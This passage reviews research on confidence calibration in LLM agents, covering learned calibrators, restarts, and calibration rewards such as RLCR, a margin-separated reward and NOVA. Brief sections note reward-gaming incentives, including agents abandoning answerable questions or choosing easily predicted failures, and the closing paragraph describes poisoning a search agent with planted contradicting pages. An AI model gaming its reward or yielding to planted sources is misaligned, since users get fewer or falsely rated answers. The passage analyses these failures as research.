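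On the factual questions, temperature scaling achieved nearly the same ECE, so the main benefit of the 48 features was a better ranking. (The temperature-scaled AUROCs differ slightly from the unscaled ones, probably because the data were split into five parts, each with its own fitted temperature.)

The ECE of 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks, because the method's Brier score there was 0.090, about what one would get by giving every run a 10% chance of success. Logistic regression can learn such a base rate through its intercept, b. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so Platt scaling, which does, would have been a fairer comparison.

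The most useful features varied by task. On GPQA they mostly described the first and last steps, while on the factual questions they were spread more evenly over dynamics, stability and position. When Zhang and colleagues pooled seven question sets, AUROC reached 0.843, higher than on any single set. The five structure features alone reached 0.783. Some of this pooled performance probably comes from recognising runs on the harder question sets rather than from spotting failures among similar tasks.

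Li and colleagues tried a similar approach on long searches, using logistic regression and decision trees to combine stated confidence with four token measures. No combination beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Their agents' final stated confidence already had an average AUROC of 0.85, so there was less room for improvement than in the table above. They also used far fewer features, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from the full set of 48.

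### New tasks and new agents

A correction fitted to one set of runs may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their calibrator on one question set and applying it unchanged to a different one. In the table, "own" means the calibrator was trained and tested on the same question set.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: transferred | ECE: own | AUROC: transferred | AUROC: own |
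|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| Short factual questions | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven question sets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Calibrators trained on a similar task worked about as well as those trained on the target task. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, was badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, but it ranked the runs as well as the calibrator trained on that exam.

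Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the agent succeeds much more often on MMLU-Pro than on the exam, and the calibrator kept predicting the higher success rate. It must have given the exam runs an average confidence of about 60%, when about 10% succeeded. If so, refitting only the constant b on a few exam runs might correct most of the error. That wouldn't be enough for the transfer to GPQA, because the ranking also got worse there.

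In the last test, a general calibrator trained on seven question sets was applied to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that often require several tools. It had a lower ECE than the calibrator trained on GAIA itself, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer 50% confidence.

These tests used the same model on different tasks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) instead varies the model on a fixed set of tasks, and it audits a different predictor. This predictor reads the text of a coding agent's actions and the feedback the agent receives, and stops the run once its confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, training the predictor on nine models and testing it on the tenth.

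The predictor stopped 2,822 runs early. Its average confidence was about 2 points too high when it predicted success and 11 points too high when it predicted failure. Some errors were larger than these averages. For example, when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, its confidence was about 97%, but only 78% of those predictions were correct.

Some of the error came from differences in how often the models succeed, so Cao adjusted for each model's actual success rate. This adjustment helps diagnose the error but can't be made in live use, because it requires knowing the outcomes. Cao also held out two models at a time to test the same predictor on both. The two models' errors usually differed little, with a median difference of 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure.

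The predictor was still 14 points too confident that GPT-5-mini would succeed and 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Both errors remained when Cao changed the training models, split the tasks in half or moved the 95% threshold, although the highest threshold left too few predictions to test the error for Claude.

Cao couldn't confirm either error on TerminalBench, where the predictor never became sure enough of success to stop a GPT-5-mini run. For Claude Opus 4.6, the error was 6 points, but with only 45 predictions, the uncertainty range was −11 to +26 points. The audit therefore gives no reason to expect predictors to fail on most new agents, but checking each one is still worthwhile because a good average can hide a large error for the agent being used.

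### Reflecting when confidence drops

Confidence can also guide what an agent does next. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a confidence score and an explanation of its doubts with every action. Both stay in its context so that a guess at step 3 doesn't look like a fact by step 10.

If the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, usually set at 80% or higher, it reflects before acting. It reads its own explanation and proposes three new actions, each with a confidence. The method scores each distinct action by adding up the confidences of the proposals for it and dividing by three. Suppose two proposals open the same page, at 90% and 60% confidence, and the third runs a new search at 95%. Opening the page scores 50% and searching scores 32%, so the agent opens the page. If the best score is still too low, the agent reflects again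 using its full history instead of only the most recent steps.

The table shows calibration at the end of the run in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld: ECE | ALFWorld: Brier score | WebShop: ECE | WebShop: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.335 | 0.288 |
| Remembering doubts | 0.109 | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.245 |
| Reflection | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.231 |
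| Both | 0.174 | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.242 |

Remembering doubts gave the lowest ECE in both settings. Adding reflection raised it slightly, possibly because reflection favours actions the model is confident in, which tends to raise the reported confidence whether or not the action is good. Reflection alone gave the lowest Brier scores, perhaps because it helped the agent succeed more often or better separated successful runs from failed ones.

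Confidence partway through a long search is a weak predictor of the outcome, so interrupting an agent when its score is low may stop it just before it would have switched to another line of search on its own.

### Restarting after a low final score

*BrowseConf* uses the confidence the agent states at the end of a run. If that confidence reaches a threshold, the agent returns its answer. Otherwise it starts again, up to ten times, and if no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the most confident answer. The threshold is the lowest confidence above which accuracy on a separate set of questions beats the overall average by a chosen margin. For example, with a 20% margin and an overall accuracy of 40%, answers above the threshold must be right at least 48% of the time.

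A new attempt can start from scratch, receive a summary of the previous attempt, or receive the earlier low-confidence answers with an instruction to find a different answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b: BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1: BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1: BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 51.1% (1) |
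| Restart from nothing | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) | 59.2% (3.43) |
| Restart with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) | 54.3% (3.68) |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |

Restarting gave large gains on BrowseComp and beat a vote among ten answers while using about half as many attempts or fewer. On the Chinese questions, DeepSeek did worse when told to rule out its earlier answers than when it started from scratch. It gets about half of these questions right on the first attempt, so the instruction may have made it abandon some correct answers.

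This method improves the answers but not the model's calibration. The threshold works because answers with higher confidence are correct more often, even though the confidence is far too high. Repeated attempts could make the confidence of accepted answers less reliable, because the model has up to ten chances to make a confident mistake on a hard question.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Right answers pass the confidence threshold 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. With one attempt per question, 30% of all answers are right, as are 63% of those that pass. If the agent instead retries until an answer passes, up to ten attempts, overall accuracy rises to 43%, but only 45% of the answers that pass are right.

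Li and colleagues compared restarting with reflection on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and Humanity's Last Exam, using two models. The models reflected when their confidence fell below 80%, or restarted with earlier answers ruled out when their final confidence was below 90%. The researchers counted every step, including those spent on reflection and repeated attempts. For both models and all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy than reflection for a similar number of steps, and accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

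The comparison measured accuracy, not calibration. Both thresholds came from the original papers, so reflection might have done better with a threshold tuned to long searches. The tasks also suited restarting, because searching the web and reading pages leave nothing to undo. An agent that has sent an email or changed a customer's order can't start again from the same point, so it may have to respond to low confidence during the run, when its confidence is least informative.

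## Training agents to report calibrated confidence

Restarts and recalibration work around unreliable stated confidence, but researchers have also tried to train models to state better-calibrated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess never scores lower.

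That explains why this training doesn't improve confidence, but not why it makes overconfidence worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward and asked for its confidence only afterwards. Average confidence, estimated roughly by adding accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), rose from 0.93 to 1.00, both on HotpotQA and on six other question sets. The trained model apparently claimed near-certainty about everything, and its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reward didn't depend on stated confidence, so this must be a side effect of learning to commit to an answer.

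### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

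The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state that probability.

Some proper scoring rules can give a model more reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. Suppose the penalty were the logarithmic score, which is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would earn 0.

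In the main test, each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two that the model needed.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
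| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence number, but expected calibration error (ECE) was still only 0.09 when the researchers told the model to skip the analysis. Giving the same analysis instructions to the model without RLCR training only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

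On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 is still high. The model also never searched for anything: the paragraphs were already in its prompt.

### A problem at zero confidence

Xuan and colleagues applied this reward to search agents and found that it gives them little incentive to search well when they state low confidence. At any stated confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%. At 0%, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one.

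Damani and colleagues' proof still holds, because a good answer with an honest confidence receives the highest reward. But training changes a model's existing behavior in small steps. The algorithm in both studies has the model try each question several times and reinforces the attempts that receive more than the group's average reward. If every attempt states 0% confidence, they all receive a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the calibrated reward even if some of the answers were right. An agent that fails often is more likely to reach this state, because low confidence is usually correct for it.

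### The margin-separated reward

Xuan and colleagues' remedy, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1 - c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters. With both set to 1, the two rewards compare as follows:

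| Stated confidence | RLCR: right | RLCR: wrong | Margin-separated: right | Margin-separated: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

At these weights, the new reward is the old one plus an extra point for being right.

The choice of weights affects whether the agent learns to be honest. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

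$$p\bigl[1 + \beta_1(1 - (1-c)^2)\bigr] - (1-p)\,\beta_2 c^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero gives the most profitable confidence, c*:

$$2p\beta_1(1 - c) = 2(1-p)\beta_2 c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c^*}{1 - c^*} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The agent maximizes its expected reward by stating odds equal to the true odds multiplied by β₁/β₂. For any true probability p between 0 and 1, the stated probability then equals p only if the two weights are equal. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best probability to state is 43% when β₂ is twice β₁ and 75% when β₁ is twice β₂.

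When both weights equal β, the formula is equivalent to RLCR with a smaller Brier penalty. Dividing the whole reward by 1 + β gives Y − λ(c − Y)², where λ = β/(1 + β). Xuan and colleagues also tested this version with λ = 1/3, which corresponds to β = 1/2. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which answers earn the most, but it does change the reward's size relative to their separate penalty for badly formatted replies. If the margin-separated reward does better than this version, the cause must be the size of the weights, a difference between them, the formatting penalty or chance.

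### Results for search agents

The agents were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a stored copy of Wikipedia. The table also includes SimpleQA Verified, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | SimpleQA Verified: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
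| Qwen2.5-3B | RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 28.5% | 0.115 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
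| Qwen3-4B | Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

RLCR always gave the lowest ECE, but it cut the 3B agent's accuracy on Natural Questions to about half of its level under ordinary training. The 7B agent lost no accuracy there but lost 16 points on SimpleQA Verified. The margin-separated reward kept accuracy near or above the ordinary level and still cut ECE by a third or more in every row. RLCR with λ = 1/3 was usually slightly worse. For the 3B agent on Natural Questions, it gave 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.307.

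The margin-separated reward also raised the 3B agent's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.600 to 0.699, which temperature scaling cannot do.

The agents don't seem to have learned graded confidence, though. For the 3B agent on Natural Questions, ECE and the Brier score were identical with each calibrated reward, at 0.091 for RLCR and 0.303 for the margin-separated version. The two measures coincide when every confidence is either 0% or 100%, because both then equal the share of answers that got the wrong extreme. If that is what happened, one can work out the rest from accuracy and AUROC:

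| Reward | Answers at 100% | Share of these right | Answers at 0% | Share of these right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 31% | 71% | 69% | Almost none |
| Margin-separated | 50% | 65% | 50% | 26% |

On this reading, the RLCR agent gave up on more than two-thirds of the questions and correctly reported that it had no chance. It could have learned to answer some of these, since an agent with ordinary training got 43% of the questions right. Its low ECE is real but not much use to someone who wants answers. With the margin-separated reward, a user should read "100%" as about 65% and "0%" as about 26%, and relabelling the scores this way would remove most of the remaining error. In Damani and colleagues' test, by contrast, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.21, so the reward can produce intermediate confidence values. It isn't clear why the search agents reported such extreme values.

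### Live search and mathematics

Xuan and colleagues then connected the trained agents to a commercial web search service and repeated the SimpleQA Verified test without further training.

| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: margin-separated | ECE: ordinary | ECE: margin-separated | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
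| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 71.0% | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% | 85.0% | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.825 | 0.765 |

ECE fell for all three agents, so the training carried over to a search tool they had never used. But AUROC also fell for two of them, which makes their confidence less useful for deciding which answers to check. For the 3B agent, most of the improvement came from the better search tool, which lowered the ordinary agent's ECE from 0.610 to 0.213. The reward lowered it by only another 0.04. The trained agent's remaining error may also be of a different kind, because if its confidence was again always 0% or 100%, about three-quarters of that error came from right answers labelled 0%.

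The reward also improved calibration in a 3B agent that could run Python, although the pilot study had found that code lowered confidence in wrong answers even with ordinary training. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 with no real change in accuracy. Calibration remained very poor on the much harder AIME problems, where ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 for 2024 and from 0.687 to 0.519 for 2025.

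Xuan and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the limits of the model's reasoning. But a model that solves a fifth of the problems could be perfectly calibrated by stating 20% confidence every time. Average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was apparently 0.78 and 0.73 on the two AIME sets and 0.83 on MATH-500, so it was only a little lower on AIME, where the agent did far worse. Training seems to have reduced the agent's usual confidence without teaching it much about which problems were hard.

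### NOVA's three rules

The rewards so far depend only on the answer and the stated confidence. NOVA, whose experiments showed how badly false passages damage calibration, also trains the model to judge what it reads. Liu and colleagues give it three rules:

1. If the passages contradict each other, ignore them and answer from memory, with the confidence that memory alone would justify.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, answer as if they weren't there.
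3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The training examples used HotpotQA questions, each with a set of three passages. Some sets combined the correct passage with at least one false one, some combined it with useless ones, and some contained nothing useful. The model wrote 16 replies to each question. In each reply, it had to classify every passage, decide whether the set pointed to one answer, apply the rules, and then give an answer and a confidence.

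A program discarded replies that it couldn't parse, that misjudged a passage or that didn't mention the rules. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 28,790 of 96,000 replies. The program then kept the reply with the lowest Brier score for each question and balanced the three kinds of passage set, leaving 1,945 examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate these replies. This method needs neither reinforcement learning nor a stronger model as a teacher.

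Choosing replies by their individual Brier scores can teach a model to be overconfident. Suppose the model gets a question right in 2 of 16 attempts and states 95% confidence in one of those two. That reply has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is better than the 0.014 for a wrong answer stated at 12%, even though 12% is close to the model's actual success rate. The model then learns to be 95% confident in an answer it got right mostly by luck. Its success rate across all 16 attempts would be a fairer target.

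The method still improved calibration for all four models. The table gives averages over four question sets. The first pair of ECE columns uses synthetic passages like those in training, and the second uses real Wikipedia passages found by the Contriever search system.

| Model | Synthetic: before | Synthetic: after | Real: before | Real: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.472 | 0.193 |
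| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.517 | 0.306 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.548 | 0.415 |

The improvement averaged 10.9 percentage points on the synthetic passages and 19.1 on the real ones. With five synthetic passages instead of three, it averaged 8.0 points. AUROC also rose for every model. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models but fell by about 5 for Llama.

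Simply putting the rules in the prompt produced about half of the average gain on the synthetic passages. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence scores without the reasoning produced no average gain. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter, although training a model to write it may help for reasons other than the rules. In the *Simpsons* example, Llama had given a wrong planet with 80% confidence. The fine-tuned version wrote that the three passages named three different planets, and it reported 10% confidence.

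### When memory is out of date

The first rule is the most doubtful, because sources that disagree can still be informative. If two of three equally reliable, independent pages support a claim and the third contradicts it, the model should be as confident in the claim as if it had read only one supporting page, but under this rule it discards all three.

The rule of falling back on what the model learned in training when sources conflict does more harm when the facts have since changed. For example, a user might ask who runs a company that replaced its chief executive last month. From training alone, the model would name the former chief executive with 95% confidence. A search returns an old page with that name and a new page with the successor's. Because the pages conflict, the model follows the rule and gives the wrong name with 95% confidence. The dates on the pages would have shown which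 name was current. People often use a search tool because the answer may have changed, and old and new pages are most likely to conflict on those questions.

Liu and colleagues accept that memory may be stale and that one of the contradictory passages may be right. They defend the rule as a cautious way to set confidence rather than a way to find the truth, and argue that it doesn't hurt accuracy. But all four of their question sets are older than the models they tested, so the results can't show what happens when the answer has changed since training.

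The same models were even worse calibrated when they answered from memory than when they used retrieved passages, so following the rule exactly would have kept them overconfident. The improvement probably comes instead from learning to state a low number when sources conflict, as in the *Simpsons* example. A better rule, which nobody has trained models to follow, might be to lower confidence, compare dates and publishers, and search again, using memory as one more source.

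### Predicting the outcome at every step

RLCR, MSCR and NOVA train only the confidence that accompanies a final answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent to state, with every action, the probability that the whole task will succeed. The agent makes six attempts at each task. Once an attempt has ended, every confidence score in it gets a reward that depends on the final outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one version the reward is

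$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 + 0.4\,c(1 - c)$$

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The last term is largest at 50% and keeps the agent from stating only 0% and 100%. Training also rewards success separately, with one point.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the simulated household. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts go on much longer, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

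The last term in the reward also shifts the confidence that earns the highest expected reward from p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with no chance of success does best by stating 14%, and one with a 5% chance does best by stating 18%. The trained agent's stated confidence averaged 16%, which suggests that the reward caused much of the remaining error. Two versions instead rewarded spread around the group's average confidence, and they had an ECE of about 0.05.

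Training also made the agent somewhat better at ranking steps by their chance of success. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, training made no detectable difference to AUROC in the early steps, so the agent had learned which tasks it would fail rather than which attempts.

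On a second text game, TextWorld, AUROC within tasks did improve over the first three steps, by 0.07. But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.506, compared with 0.517 for an agent trained without a calibration reward. The improvement was therefore from slightly below chance to chance, and Hathidara doesn't attribute it to the calibration reward.

This combined reward shares RLCR's weakness that an agent reporting 0% confidence earns no more for succeeding than for failing. The success rate in ALFWorld still stayed at 19% to 20%, close to the original 20%. The terms that reward spread may have helped by keeping confidence away from zero. But success didn't improve with the uncalibrated reward either, so the agent was hardly learning the task, and the test can't show whether the calibrated reward would have held it back.

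A separate experiment trained the agent on recorded attempts. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments tested. Training made the agent's text far more predictable, and in two of the environments low entropy was then associated with failure rather than success. In WebShop, the simulated shop, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.806 to 0.430, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.462 to 0.850. A monitor that relied on entropy would have needed replacing after this training.

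### What these methods haven't been tested on

None of the four studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the one test at that size was inconclusive. Hathidara's 14B agent improved its AUROC by 0.032, with an uncertainty range of −0.016 to +0.073. Larger agents may need less correction, since their confidence already varies more with the difficulty of a search. But they might also exploit the reward in ways that small models miss, such as by choosing failures that are easy to predict.

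The training methods in all four studies also require a clear label of right or wrong. A research report may contain a hundred claims, some correct, some partly correct and some that depend on judgment, so one number can't describe it. The reward would have to apply to each claim separately, and every claim would have to be checked. Hathidara cites LoVeC, a method that trains confidence for long texts, but places it outside agent settings.

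Hostile sources are the hardest case, and NOVA's synthetic false passages are the closest approximation to them, but nobody wrote those passages to defeat the trained model. Someone who knew the model's first rule could make an agent disregard every accurate page by publishing a single page that contradicts them. Publishing several false pages that agree might work even better, because the agent would have no conflict to notice. Before fine-tuning, Llama's average ECE was 0.78 when all of its passages were false, and NOVA's training examples included no sets made up entirely of false passages.
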